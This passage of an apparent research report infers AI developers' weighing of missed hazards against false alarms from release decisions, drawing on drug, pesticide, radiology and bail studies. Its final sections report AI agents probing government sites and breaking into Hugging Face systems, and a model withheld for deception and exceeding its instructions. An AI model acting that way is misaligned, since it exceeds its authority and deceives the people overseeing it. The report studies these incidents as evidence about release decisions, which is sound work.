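In the easier case, the observer knows in what way the decision-maker is suboptimal. For example, an emergency doctor might consider only blood pressure and heart rate, but apply the best possible rule to them. The observer then calculates the probability of a heart attack given those two measurements alone and looks for the probability at which the doctor's decisions switch. The formula for the required number of decisions is the same as before, but uses the density of these new probabilities.

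For an AI developer, the correction could be large. Suppose a company judges its models only by their score on a hacking test, and two models get the same score, which corresponds to a 10% chance of hazard. Other evidence, which the company ignores, would put one of them at 2% and the other at 18%. The company holds both back. An observer who used all the evidence would conclude from the 2% model that k is above 49, but the company acted on the 10% estimate, so its choice shows only that k is above 9.

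Inference is harder when the observer has a list of possible shortcomings but doesn't know which applies. The company might look only at the hacking score, only at the opinion of outside testers, or at both, so the observer must work out what evidence it uses as well as where its threshold lies. The number of decisions that Laidlaw and Russell's theorem requires then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and with the variety of rules on the list. The theorem also requires a technical condition, which is roughly that no other way of using the evidence matches the company's rule at its true threshold but not at nearby ones. Without this condition, the observer may be unable to identify the threshold even with unlimited data.

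Laidlaw and Russell show that an observer can't recover the cost ratio by assuming only that a developer's decisions are close to the best available. If few cases lie between 30% and 70%, a decision-maker whose costs imply a threshold of 70% loses very little by using 30%. An observer who allows for such small losses can't tell this decision-maker from one whose costs imply 30%.

### Choosing among several actions

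Developers have more than two options. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access among the strategies that different levels of risk may call for. Economists usually analyse such choices with a random-utility model, which splits the appeal of each option into a part the analyst can explain and a random part for everything else. For an AI release, the random part could include a rival's launch date or a persuasive argument in a meeting.

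Take four actions, and let M and F again be the costs of a missed hazard and a false alarm. Delay costs D whether or not the model is hazardous. A mitigation, such as a filter, costs S in lost usefulness and leaves a share r of the expected harm. The expected losses are:

- release: qM
- release with mitigation: rqM + S
- delay: D
- cancel: (1 − q)F

If the random parts are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the result is the multinomial logit model. Writing L for expected loss, the probability of choosing action a is

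P(a) = exp(−L_a/β) / [sum of exp(−L_b/β) over all four actions b]

Here β measures how much the unexplained factors matter. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) study language models' medical decisions using a version with three actions, one of which is to defer at a flat cost. They fit it by maximum likelihood, choosing the costs that make the observed actions most probable.

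To see how the model behaves, measure all costs in units of F, so that F = 1, and suppose that M = 19, D = 0.3, S = 0.1, r = 0.2 and β = 0.25. The model then predicts these choices:

| Action | q = 1% | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 34% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| Release with mitigation | 42% | 48% | 9% |
| Delay | 22% | 46% | 81% |
| Cancel | 1% | 3% | 11% |

At 5%, the threshold for k = 19, release and cancellation are equally likely, as the simple rule implies. But both are rare, because the developer has two better options. Without the random part, this developer would switch from full release to mitigated release when the harm that the mitigation prevents, (1 − r)qM, exceeds its cost S, which happens at q = 0.1/(0.8 × 19), or about 0.66%. An observer who counted the filter as holding back would put the threshold at 0.66% and report a k of 151, when the true value is 19.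 An effective filter with a small S can therefore make a developer look far more averse to missed hazards than it is. The bounds from single decisions have the same weakness, since they assume a choice between full release and cancellation.

### Which ratios the choices reveal

Comparing two actions at a time shows what the data can determine. For release and cancellation, the formula gives

ln[P(release)/P(cancel)] = F/β − q(F + M)/β

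This is a straight line in q that starts at F/β and falls by (F + M)/β per unit of q. Dividing the rate of fall by the starting height gives 1 + k. In the example, the line starts at 4 and falls by 80 per unit of q, so k = 80/4 − 1 = 19. Comparing release with delay gives D/F in the same way, and comparing release with mitigated release gives S/F and r.

The absolute costs remain unknown, as they do with only two actions, because multiplying every cost and β by the same number doesn't change any choice. Bierlaire explains in *Derivation of the logit model* that analysts can identify only the products of the scale and the coefficients from the data, so they usually set the scale to 1. Yamin and colleagues do this and report only ratios: the costs of a false negative and of deferring, each divided by the cost of a false positive. Bierlaire stresses that the scale still exists, and it matters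 when comparing developers. A company with larger fitted coefficients may face larger costs or may decide more consistently, so companies can be compared on k but not on their coefficients. When unexplained factors completely dominate the decision, the model predicts that each of the four actions has a 25% chance. When those factors vanish, the developer always picks the action with the lowest cost, which restores the sharp thresholds of inverse decision theory.

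The calculation depends on q, just as the simple bounds do. If an observer overestimated the developer's probabilities by a factor of two, the line would appear half as steep, and k would come out as 40/4 − 1 = 9. That is why Yamin and colleagues asked each language model for its probabilities separately from its decisions. The observer also needs decisions at different values of q, because a single value gives one point on the line and no slope. If a developer never cancels anything, its choices could still determine M/D, the cost of a missed hazard relative to that of a delay, but they would give only an upper bound on k, because they show only that cancellation has a high cost compared with the alternatives.

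The estimate of k also depends heavily on how the analyst categorizes decisions. Publishing a model's weights, which lets anyone run it, is hard to treat as the same action as offering the model on the company's own servers. Commey adds a one-time loss to open-weight release in the baseline case, because nobody can recall the copies. Keeping a model for internal use may look like cancellation from outside, yet the company could gain a great deal from it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of 20 interviewees who clearly addressed the question, half expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal and only 20% expected public deployment. If internal use is valuable enough that the company gives up little by not releasing the model, an analyst who codes the decision as an ordinary cancellation will overestimate k.

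The logit formula assumes that adding an option doesn't change the relative probabilities of the existing ones, which economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Stata's *Random utility models, assumptions, and estimation* illustrates this with commuters who are twice as likely to drive as to walk. If a new bus attracts a quarter of them, the model predicts that 50% will drive and 25% will walk, even if the bus would mostly attract people who used to walk. Now suppose that a developer fully releases 40% of its models, delays 40% and releases 20% with a filter. If a second, nearly identical filter becomes available, the two filters would probably share the original 20%. The logit model instead gives the new filter the same weight as the old one, so full releases, delays and filtered releases each make up a third of the total. More flexible models allow similar options to share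 some of their unexplained appeal, but they have more quantities to estimate.

Laidlaw and Russell object that models that treat mistakes as random error can't handle people who are systematically wrong, such as a safety team that always ignores one kind of evidence. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, noted that researchers can use, or misuse, the multinomial logit without any theory of choice behind it. A good fit would show only that the formula describes the developer's decisions, not that the developer weighs expected costs.

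### What a delay buys

A developer usually delays a release to learn something, and what it expects to learn affects its choice as much as k does. The four-action model omits this and treats delay only as a cost.

Doctors face the same problem when they can order a test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes how Pauker and Kassirer extended their threshold model to cover this case by replacing the single treatment threshold with two. Testing makes sense only when the probability of disease lies between them, because even a positive result wouldn't justify treatment below the lower threshold, and even a negative result wouldn't rule out treatment above the upper one. A costly or harmful test narrows that range.

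Mistaking a decision to test for a decision to treat can greatly distort the inferred weights. For stable hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis, de Rooij and colleagues estimated from clinicians' answers to hypothetical cases that they would treat once the probability of tuberculosis reached 79.6%. Given the accuracy of a standard test, testing is worthwhile from a probability of 8.2%. An observer who took this lower figure for the treatment threshold would conclude that the clinicians considered a missed case about 11 times as bad as a needless treatment, whereas the actual treatment threshold implies that they considered it only about a quarter as bad.

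A two-period example shows how this affects release decisions. In period one, a developer can release a model, cancel it or delay it for a test. The test flags 90% of hazardous models and clears 90% of safe ones. In period two, the developer cancels the model if the test flagged it and releases it otherwise. In units of F, the expected cost of delaying is

D + 0.1(1 − q) + 0.1qk

The three terms are the cost of the delay, the expected cost of cancelling a safe model that the test flagged, and the expected cost of releasing a hazardous model that it missed.

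Suppose k = 4 and testing is quick, so D = 0.05. At q = 10%, releasing costs 0.4, cancelling costs 0.9 and delaying costs 0.05 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.18. The developer therefore delays. Without the option to test, it would have released the model, because q is below its 20% threshold. An observer who treated the delay as a cancellation would conclude that k is above 9.

A second developer cares far more about missed hazards than this one does, with k = 19, but has to wait so long for the same test that D = 0.8.

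| Probability of hazard | k = 4, quick test | k = 19, slow test |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Release | Release |
| 4.5% | Delay | Release |
| 10% | Delay | Cancel |
| 30% | Delay | Cancel |
| 70% | Cancel | Cancel |

The developer with the lower k delays whenever q is between about 4% and 65%. The other never delays, because at D = 0.8 the drawbacks of testing always outweigh its benefits. When q is 4.5%, it releases a model that the less averse developer would delay to test. Ranking the two developers by how often they delay would therefore put their cost ratios in the wrong order.

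An observer who knows D and the accuracy of the test can still infer something about k from a delay. In the example at q = 10%, preferring delay to release implies that k is above (0.05 + 0.09)/0.09, or about 1.6. Preferring delay to cancellation implies that k is below (0.81 − 0.05)/0.01, or 76. These bounds are far apart, and the decision after the test doesn't help much. A clean result lowers the probability of hazard from 10% to about 1.2%, and releasing then shows only that k is below 81. A flag raises the probability to 50%, and cancelling then shows only that k is above 1. The cost ratio is harder to infer when the test is good, because a good test improves the developer's decisions by moving its beliefs away from its threshold.

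The value of further evidence can also vary greatly from one decision to the next. Epanomeritakis and Viviano (2026), in *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?*, calculate the most that is worth spending on a follow-up study. Across 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout of each, this maximum had a median of about $3,500 and a mean of $310,000. Under their rule, a $500,000 follow-up study would be worth doing for only three of the programmes. A developer with a constant k might therefore delay one model for months and release the next immediately. Their rule minimises worst-case regret instead of expected cost, so it doesn't use the probability q, and an observer couldn't apply the bounds above to a developer that followed it. It also leaves out the benefits lost while waiting, which for an AI company could be most of the loss from a delay.

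### Repeated testing

Real developers can test, reconsider and test again. Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study a decision-maker who can stop at any time and for whom each new observation has a fixed cost. The best policy is to continue while the probability lies between two thresholds and to stop once it crosses either one. They set the cost of an observation to 1 and estimate the costs of the two errors relative to it.

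The observer needs only the final decisions, the average time spent testing and whether each case was truly hazardous, not the evidence itself. These data must come from several settings in which the costs of error differ but the quality and cost of the tests stay the same. The method then checks whether the policy used in each setting would have cost less there than the policies used in the others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains that this is manageable because an analyst can convert the many-step problem into an equivalent single-step choice.

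Even so, the decisions only narrow the costs to a set of possible values. In a simulation with three settings and 100,000 trials, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy recovered a region of cost pairs for each setting. Each region contained the true costs, but every other point in it fit the decisions equally well. An AI developer's record would contain far fewer decisions, and nobody learns the true state of a model that the developer never releases.

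### Delays that change the risk

Delay can also reduce the hazard itself. OpenAI said that it took half a year to study GPT-4's safety, assess its risks and refine the model before launch, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Refining a model changes it, so q at the end of such a period describes a different model from q at the start. An observer would have to know how much safer the company expected the work to make the model before inferring anything from the length of the delay.

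Delaying a release can also reduce risk without changing the model, by giving defenders time to prepare. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser before the model's public release. The value of early access depends on how fast defenders work. In Commey's model, it gives them an exclusive advantage only if they deploy their protections before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If attackers take 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, as Commey assumes, three months of early access gives defenders a 57% chance of deploying in time if they need three months on average, and a 20% chance if they need a year. A developer that expects fast patching therefore has more reason to delay than one that expects slow patching, even if both have the same k.

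## Cost ratios estimated for regulators, judges and doctors

Economists have estimated how drug regulators, pesticide regulators and radiologists weigh errors similar to an AI developer's false alarms and missed hazards. They have also tested whether bail judges weigh such errors consistently. Each study uses an assumption to fill a gap in its data, so its results are only as reliable as that assumption.

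### The drug approval standard

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug that doesn't work and has side effects, which corresponds to a missed hazard, or reject one that works, which corresponds to a false alarm. Its standard gives an ineffective drug at most a 2.5% chance of passing a trial. Trial designers usually enrol enough patients to give an effective drug about an 80% chance of passing.

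Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, worked out which costs would make this standard the best one. In their model, a trial gives the drug a score, and the FDA approves the drug if the score is above a cutoff. If the cutoff is the best available, moving it slightly can't reduce the expected cost, so the two risks must balance for a drug that scores exactly at the cutoff:

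p₀C₁φ(z_α) = p₁C₂φ(z_β)

Before the trial, the drug has probability p₀ of being useless and p₁ of being effective. C₁ is the cost of approving a useless drug, C₂ is the cost of rejecting an effective one, and φ is the height of the bell curve. The cutoff lies z_α = 1.96 standard errors above the average score of a useless drug and z_β = 0.84 below that of an effective one. Rearranging gives

k = C₁/C₂ = (p₁/p₀) · exp[(z_α² − z_β²)/2]

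Montazerhodjat and Lo assume that the drug is equally likely to be useless or effective. The formula then gives k = exp[(3.84 − 0.71)/2], or about 4.8, so the standard makes sense for someone who thinks approving a useless drug is almost five times as bad as rejecting an effective one.

But k falls to 3.0 if the trial is large enough to give an effective drug a 90% chance of passing, and to 1.8 at 95%. Only the number of patients differs between these cases, and Montazerhodjat and Lo acknowledge that the true cost ratio shouldn't depend on the size of the trial. The assumed odds that a drug works matter even more. If only one in ten drugs entering such trials worked, p₁/p₀ would be 1/9 and k would be about 0.5, which would mean that the FDA considered rejecting a good drug twice as bad as approving a useless one.

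Most of the paper is advice on how strict drug approval should be. It uses data on death and disability to estimate how much harm each of the two errors does for 25 diseases, and recommends allowing an ineffective drug a 27.9% chance of approval for pancreatic cancer but only 1.2% for prostate cancer. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. These recommendations also depend on the assumed probability that a drug works. In the 2015 version, raising that probability from 50% to 60% for pancreatic cancer drugs raises the recommended chance of approving an ineffective one from 27.9% to 51.2%.

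The calculation of k uses only the standard, not approval decisions. According to Montazerhodjat and Lo, medicine took its conventional error rates from other industries, particularly manufacturing. The FDA may therefore never have weighed the two errors as a k of 4.8 suggests.

### The price of a cancer case in pesticide decisions

Cropper, Evans and colleagues (1992), in *The Determinants of Pesticide Regulation*, did use decisions. Between 1975 and 1989, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed 19 pesticides that caused cancer in laboratory animals, and decided crop by crop whether farmers could go on using them. The law required it to weigh risks against benefits. Cropper and colleagues analysed 242 of these decisions, on 18 of the pesticides, with a random-utility model in which the EPA cancels a use when

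a₁ × risk + a₂ × benefit + other factors > 0

The other factors include comments from interest groups and a random term. The estimate of a₁ should be positive and that of a₂ negative. A record of decisions still reveals only a ratio, but because the model measures benefits in dollars, −a₁/a₂ is the dollar amount of benefit to farmers that the EPA would give up to prevent one case of cancer.

For the workers who apply pesticides, the price was about $35 million per case in 1986 dollars. One version of the calculation goes as follows:

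1. The coefficient on risk is 0.00067 for each additional cancer case per million workers exposed for a 35-year career.
2. To convert this to cases per year, multiply by 35 million and divide by the number of workers exposed, which Cropper and colleagues assume to be 10,000. The result is about 2.35.
3. Divide by 0.066, the size of the coefficient on $1 million of benefit, to get $35.5 million.

The EPA seldom reported how many workers were exposed, and the paper gives a range of a few dozen to a few thousand per use. Assuming 1,000 workers instead of 10,000 would raise the price to $355 million. Even if 10,000 is right, the standard error is $19.5 million, so a 95% interval would run from below zero to about $74 million.

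For people who eat the treated food, the same method gives only $60,000 per case. Cropper and colleagues suggest that the EPA may care more about workers because they are identifiable and face much larger individual risks. They also suggest that officials may have discounted the published risks to consumers, which assumed the maximum legal residue on every acre of the crop. If officials believed the risks were a tenth of the published figures, their true price per case was $600,000. The data can't show whether officials cared less about consumers or doubted the published risks.

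The effective sample is also smaller than the 245 uses originally collected. One fungicide, captan, accounts for 65 of those uses and 44 of the 96 cancellations, and decisions about the same chemical are unlikely to be independent. The EPA had published an estimate of the risk to workers for only 129 of the 245.

Comments from environmental groups also made cancellation more likely, while comments from growers made it less likely. Including these comments didn't significantly change the price per cancer case. Cropper and colleagues also tested whether regulators ignore benefits once a risk passes a fixed "bright line", and found no significant evidence that they do. Some AI safety frameworks read like bright lines, and a developer that actually followed one would reveal no trade-off above it.

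### Marginal and average cases

Neither of these estimates uses what happened after the decisions. When outcomes are known, researchers can estimate a decision-maker's threshold with an outcome test, which measures how often the riskiest cases let through turn out badly. If a judge releases defendants with up to a 20% risk of failing to appear in court, about 20% of the riskiest defendants released will fail to appear.

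The average among everyone released is a poor substitute, because it also depends on how many easy cases the judge got. In this invented example, two judges each released 100 defendants.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk defendants released (2% fail to appear) | 90 | 10 |
| Defendants released at the judge's threshold | 10 | 90 |
| Failure rate at the threshold | 20% | 10% |
| Average failure rate | 3.8% | 9.2% |
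| k calculated from the average | 25 | 10 |
| True k | 4 | 9 |

Judge B is stricter but has the higher average failure rate, so ranking the judges by their averages gets their strictness backwards. If a judge follows a threshold, the average failure rate can't exceed that threshold, so a k calculated from the average is never too low and is usually too high. The error can be large. Under the drug standard, with the 50/50 assumption and 80% power, a drug that scores exactly at the cutoff has a 17% chance of being useless, which gives the k of 4.8. Only 3% of all approved drugs would be useless, and calculating k from that figure would give 32.

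Researchers can sometimes compare judges to isolate the group of defendants who were nearly detained, which case files don't show. Suppose that a strict judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants, of whom five fail to appear, and a lenient judge releases 80, of whom seven fail to appear. If the court assigns defendants to judges at random, the two groups should be alike. The ten additional releases then account for the two additional failures, a rate of 20%, which must lie between the two judges' thresholds. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) is a guide to the many kinds of economic research that use random assignment to judges and other officials.

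The comparison works only if both judges rank defendants in the same order and differ only in how far down that ranking they release. If one judge is better at predicting who will appear in court, the additional failures to appear may not come from the additional defendants released.

### Radiologists with different skill

Chest X-rays provide strong evidence that professionals differ in skill as well as in caution. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021) studied 4,663,840 cases that 3,199 radiologists read for the emergency departments of US veterans' hospitals. Diagnosing pneumonia is like holding back an AI model, and sending the patient home without a diagnosis is like releasing it. Once a patient has taken antibiotics, it is often impossible to tell whether the diagnosis was right. But a patient with undiagnosed pneumonia tends to come back, so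 Chan and colleagues counted a miss if the patient was diagnosed with pneumonia within the next ten days. Patients generally got whichever radiologist was on call, which made the assignment close to random.

Radiologists who diagnosed pneumonia in more patients also missed more cases. If all radiologists were equally skilled, those who diagnosed more patients would have missed fewer cases, or at least no more. Comparing strict and lenient decision-makers in these data would lead to the absurd conclusion that diagnosing and treating pneumonia makes patients more likely to return with it.

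Differences in skill can explain this even if every radiologist has the same k. Suppose two radiologists each see 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have pneumonia, and both have k = 6.7, so they diagnose anyone whose probability of pneumonia is above 13%. The more skilled one narrows the suspected cases down to 100 patients, 45 of whom are ill. The less skilled one is left with 200 suspected cases, 40 of whom are ill. Both diagnose all their suspected cases, since 45% and 20% are both above 13%. The less skilled radiologist therefore diagnoses twice as many people and also misses twice as many cases, ten instead of five. An observer who saw only the diagnosis rates would think this radiologist was much more worried about missing pneumonia.

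Earlier studies often ruled out this explanation by assumption. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2016) separated doctors' general tendency to order scans from differences in how much their patients stood to benefit. According to Chan and colleagues, that study assumed that all doctors rank patients equally well, so differences in their thresholds could not come from differences in diagnostic skill.

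Chan and colleagues instead estimated skill and preferences together. In their model, each radiologist sees a noisy signal of the patient's condition and chooses the cutoff that minimises expected loss, given the signal's accuracy. Because patients were randomly assigned, pneumonia should be equally common among every radiologist's patients, so a radiologist's diagnosis and miss rates together give evidence about both skill and preferences. On average, radiologists treated a missed pneumonia as 6.71 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. The ratio ranged from 5.60 at the 10th percentile of radiologists to 7.91 at the 90th, which corresponds to diagnosing pneumonia when its probability exceeds about 15% and 11% respectively. Variation in skill explained 39% of the variation in diagnoses and 78% of the variation in misses.

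This is the most direct estimate of k across the four settings, but it depends on the model's assumptions. Without those about the shape of the signals, the data show only that between 1.5% and 7.3% of patients had pneumonia, whereas the model's estimate is 5.1%. Some patients may have developed pneumonia after the X-ray or gone to a different hospital system, and the treating physician also influenced the diagnosis. The model also assumes that radiologists choose the best cutoff for their own level of skill. If some of them overestimate how well they read X-rays, the estimate of k may be too low.

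### Bail judges who make mistakes

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) tests whether decision-makers judge risk correctly instead of assuming that they do. The data cover 569,256 decisions in New York City between 2008 and 2013 about whether to release a defendant before trial. The city's judges are supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to appear in court. If a judge detained a defendant, we don't know whether the defendant would have appeared.

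Rambachan's method starts by dividing what is known about a defendant into two groups of characteristics. Some, such as race or age, may affect how bad the judge considers each error, for example because the judge is prejudiced or lenient towards the young. Others, such as a history of missed court dates, may affect only the judge's estimate of the risk. The assumption that these characteristics have no effect on costs is called an exclusion restriction. It implies that a judge applies a single threshold t to all defendants of the same race and age, so that

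failure rate of any released group ≤ t ≤ failure rate of any detained group

Suppose that, among defendants of the same race and age, the riskiest group that a judge releases fails to appear 20% of the time, and the safest group that the judge detains would have failed to appear at most 30% of the time. Then t is between 20% and 30%, so k is between 2.3 and 4. If the two figures were 40% and 25%, no k could explain the judge's decisions, because the judge would have released people who were riskier than some of those detained. The test allows each judge to have a different k and to learn things in the courtroom that the files don't contain.

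Random assignment provides the upper limit for detained defendants. New York rotates its bail judges through courtrooms and shifts, so defendants have little influence over which judge they get. Suppose a strict judge releases 60 of 100 similar defendants and 6 fail to appear, while a lenient judge releases 90 of another 100 and 12 fail to appear. If the lenient judge had also released the other 10, anywhere from none to all of them might have failed to appear, so the total for 100 such defendants would be between 12 and 22. Subtracting the strict judge's 6 leaves 6 to 16 failures among the 40 defendants that judge detained, or 15% to 40%. Unlike the outcome test, this calculation doesn't require the judges to be equally skilled.

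Rambachan applied the test to the 25 busiest judges, who had each heard at least 5,000 cases. Five to eight of them (20% to 32%), depending on which characteristics Rambachan allowed to affect costs, made decisions that no threshold could explain. The version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Rambachan (2024), also reports a minimum of 20%. The inconsistent judges treated high-risk and low-risk defendants as more alike than they were, and their worst errors all involved defendants in the riskiest or safest fifth.

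These percentages are minimums, and a judge who passed the test may still have made mistakes. A judge could also fail it because the exclusion restriction is wrong. For example, if judges fear the publicity when a defendant with a long record absconds, that record affects how much they mind the error as well as how likely it is. Rambachan proves that the test can't detect mistakes without such assumptions. If every characteristic may affect how judges weigh errors, or if detained defendants could have behaved in any way, some set of preferences will fit almost any set of decisions. Even with the assumptions, the method gives a range for each judge's k, and Rambachan doesn't report a single figure.

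### What AI release decisions have in common with these cases

| Setting | Decisions used | Are outcomes seen? | Random assignment? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval | None, only the standard | Not used | No | k of 1.8 to 4.8, depending on trial size |
| Pesticides | 242, on 18 chemicals | No, the study uses the EPA's risk estimates | No | $35 million per worker's cancer case, $60,000 per consumer's |
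| Bail | 569,256 | Only for released defendants | Approximately | No k fits at least 20% of the judges tested |
| Pneumonia | 4,663,840 | Only for undiagnosed patients | Approximately | Average k of 6.71 |

AI release decisions resemble bail and pneumonia decisions in that harm from full release can appear only if the developer releases the model, but they lack the features that made this problem manageable for Rambachan and for Chan and colleagues. Each company decides about its own models, so no stricter or more lenient company decides about a comparable set. An outcome test would also require the harm rate among models that a developer only just decided to release, and a handful of models is too few to calculate it.

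An exclusion restriction would be hard to defend for a model's capability, the most obvious measure of risk. A model that is better at finding software flaws is more dangerous if misused, but it is probably also worth more to paying customers, so its score on a hacking test affects the cost of a false alarm as well as the probability of harm. A better candidate might be the discovery, shortly before launch, that a safety filter is easy to bypass. That changes the risk of releasing on schedule without making the model more valuable. But fixing the filter may take time, and the analysis would have to include the cost of that delay.

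Differences in testing skill are likely to matter as well. A developer with crude safety tests could hold back more models than a rival and still release more hazardous ones, just as the less skilled radiologist diagnoses pneumonia in more patients and also misses more cases. An observer who compared how often the two companies hold models back would learn little about their cost ratios without also knowing how good their tests were.

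The pesticide study is the closest match to the AI case. It covered few decisions, many of them related, with no random assignment and no observed outcomes. Cropper and colleagues could still estimate a price because the EPA had published figures for many of the risks and benefits it was weighing. To do the same for an AI developer, an observer would need the company's estimate of the probability of harm for each model and some measure of what would be lost by holding the model back. The observer would also need reason to think the decision-makers believed those numbers.

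## The public record of AI release decisions

To repeat the pesticide study for an AI developer, an observer would first need a list of the developer's release decisions. AI companies don't publish one, so the observer would have to assemble it from company statements, safety documents and news reports.

### What an entry would contain

The first well-known entry would be GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It therefore published only the smallest of four versions, about a twelfth of the size of the largest, and followed with the others in May, August and November. A dataset could record this in seven fields:

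- Date: February 14, 2019
- Developer: OpenAI
- Action: staged release
- Length: 264 days, until the largest version came out on November 5
- Stated reason: risk of malicious use
- Safeguards added: none to the model, though outside researchers studied possible misuse in the meantime
- Later reversal: full release in November, if the last stage counts as a reversal

Even in this simple case, a coder could record the events as one delay of almost nine months or as four decisions, the first three to hold back the largest version and the last to release it. Four entries would look like more evidence than one, but the decisions all concerned the same model, and OpenAI made them for much the same reasons.

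An eighth field recording the company's own rules at the time would also be useful. A delay that those rules required is weaker evidence of how the company then weighed false alarms against missed hazards than a delay it chose freely. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, Anthropic had agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but softened that language in February 2026.

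### Decisions from 2025 and early 2026

In summer 2025 OpenAI twice postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. In June its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model would miss its planned date because the research team had done something unexpected and impressive. On July 11 he postponed it again to allow more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, and noted that the company could not take the weights back after publishing them. OpenAI released the model on August 5, about three weeks later than it had planned in July. OpenAI gave a safety reason only for the July delay, so only that delay is evidence about k. A coder who treated the two as a single delay would attribute too much of it to caution.

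OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April 2025 without a system card, the report on safety tests that usually accompanies a new model. The company said GPT-4.1 would not get one because it was not a frontier model. The action is easy to code as a full release, but the reason field is nearly empty. OpenAI may have tested the model and found little risk, in which case the decision was easy and reveals almost nothing about k, or it may have tested the model less than it should have, which might suggest a low k.

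When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had not established whether the model could substantially help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but could no longer rule this out. It added filters against such help and tightened the security around the model's weights. This is a clear case of release with mitigation, and how much we can infer about k from it depends on how burdensome the filters were.

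In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, partly so that they could use the model to fix their software. An observer who coded this decision simply as withholding would wrongly attribute the whole restriction to a fear of missed hazards.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because the model might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in the company's safety framework. Axios wrote that month that OpenAI was pausing parts of its work on the model. In September, Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* described the same episode as a slower release to allow more safety testing. OpenAI may therefore have paused development, delayed the launch, or done both.

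The date is uncertain too. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) described this as the company's second halt in three months. By that count, the first came in July, after OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The August slowdown could be part of the July halt or a third decision. A dataset built from headlines might also count the September halt twice, because Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI halts AI training over rouge agents* (2026) is the same news agency story under another headline.

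OpenAI released the model on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model was the company's first to reach the Critical level and lists its safeguards, which include stronger protection against harmful cyber actions, monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever the model uses tools, and a way to make the model refuse more requests from users flagged as high-risk.

Whether this was a full release depends on the user and the intended use. The safety overview calls the model the most capable that OpenAI had "ever broadly deployed", while Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, emphasised that the rollout was phased. According to Axios, a limited set of organisations got access first, and paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers would get the most powerful cyber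 capabilities.

The coding matters because it can reverse what the decision implies about k. If OpenAI put the probability of hazard at 5%, coding the decision as a full release would imply that k was below 19, while coding it as holding back would imply that k was above 19. It is probably most accurate to make two entries, one for releasing the model for general use and one for restricting its hacking abilities, each with its own probability of harm.

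Axios suggested that the Astra slowdown might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Mythos Preview had been restricted four months earlier, so this is true only if restricting access to a finished model doesn't count as slowing it.

### Whether OpenAI delayed or cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) says the news came out through the *Wall Street Journal*. The model had scored poorly on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what its developers and users intend. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions when pursuing a task. OpenAI gave up something valuable by withholding it, since people expected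 a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

News organisations differed on whether OpenAI had cancelled or delayed the release of its new model. AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) and the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) treat the decision as final, while the Associated Press called it a delay. The word "shelves" in Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) could mean either. Hale (2026) used "pulls" in the headline, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, but predicted delays in the summary.

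On November 17, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, which *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new frontier model for the hardest projects. The launch didn't resolve the disagreement. If GPT-6.2 is essentially a repaired GPT-6.1, OpenAI delayed a model by a few weeks, but if it is a different model, OpenAI cancelled one and later released another.

| Field | Coded as a cancellation | Coded as a delay |
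|---|---|---|
| Date | September 28, 2026 | September 28, 2026 |
| Action | Cancel | Delay |
| Length | Permanent | 17 to 47 days, depending on the planned day in October |
| Stated reason | Poor results on alignment tests | Poor results on alignment tests |
| Safeguards added | None, since nobody outside received the model | Whatever OpenAI changed between GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 |
| Later reversal | None | Launch of GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 |

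Both columns give the day the public found out. OpenAI may have decided on the cancellation before then, perhaps before it paused training a few days earlier. If so, an observer who took the pause as a cause of the cancellation would have the order wrong.

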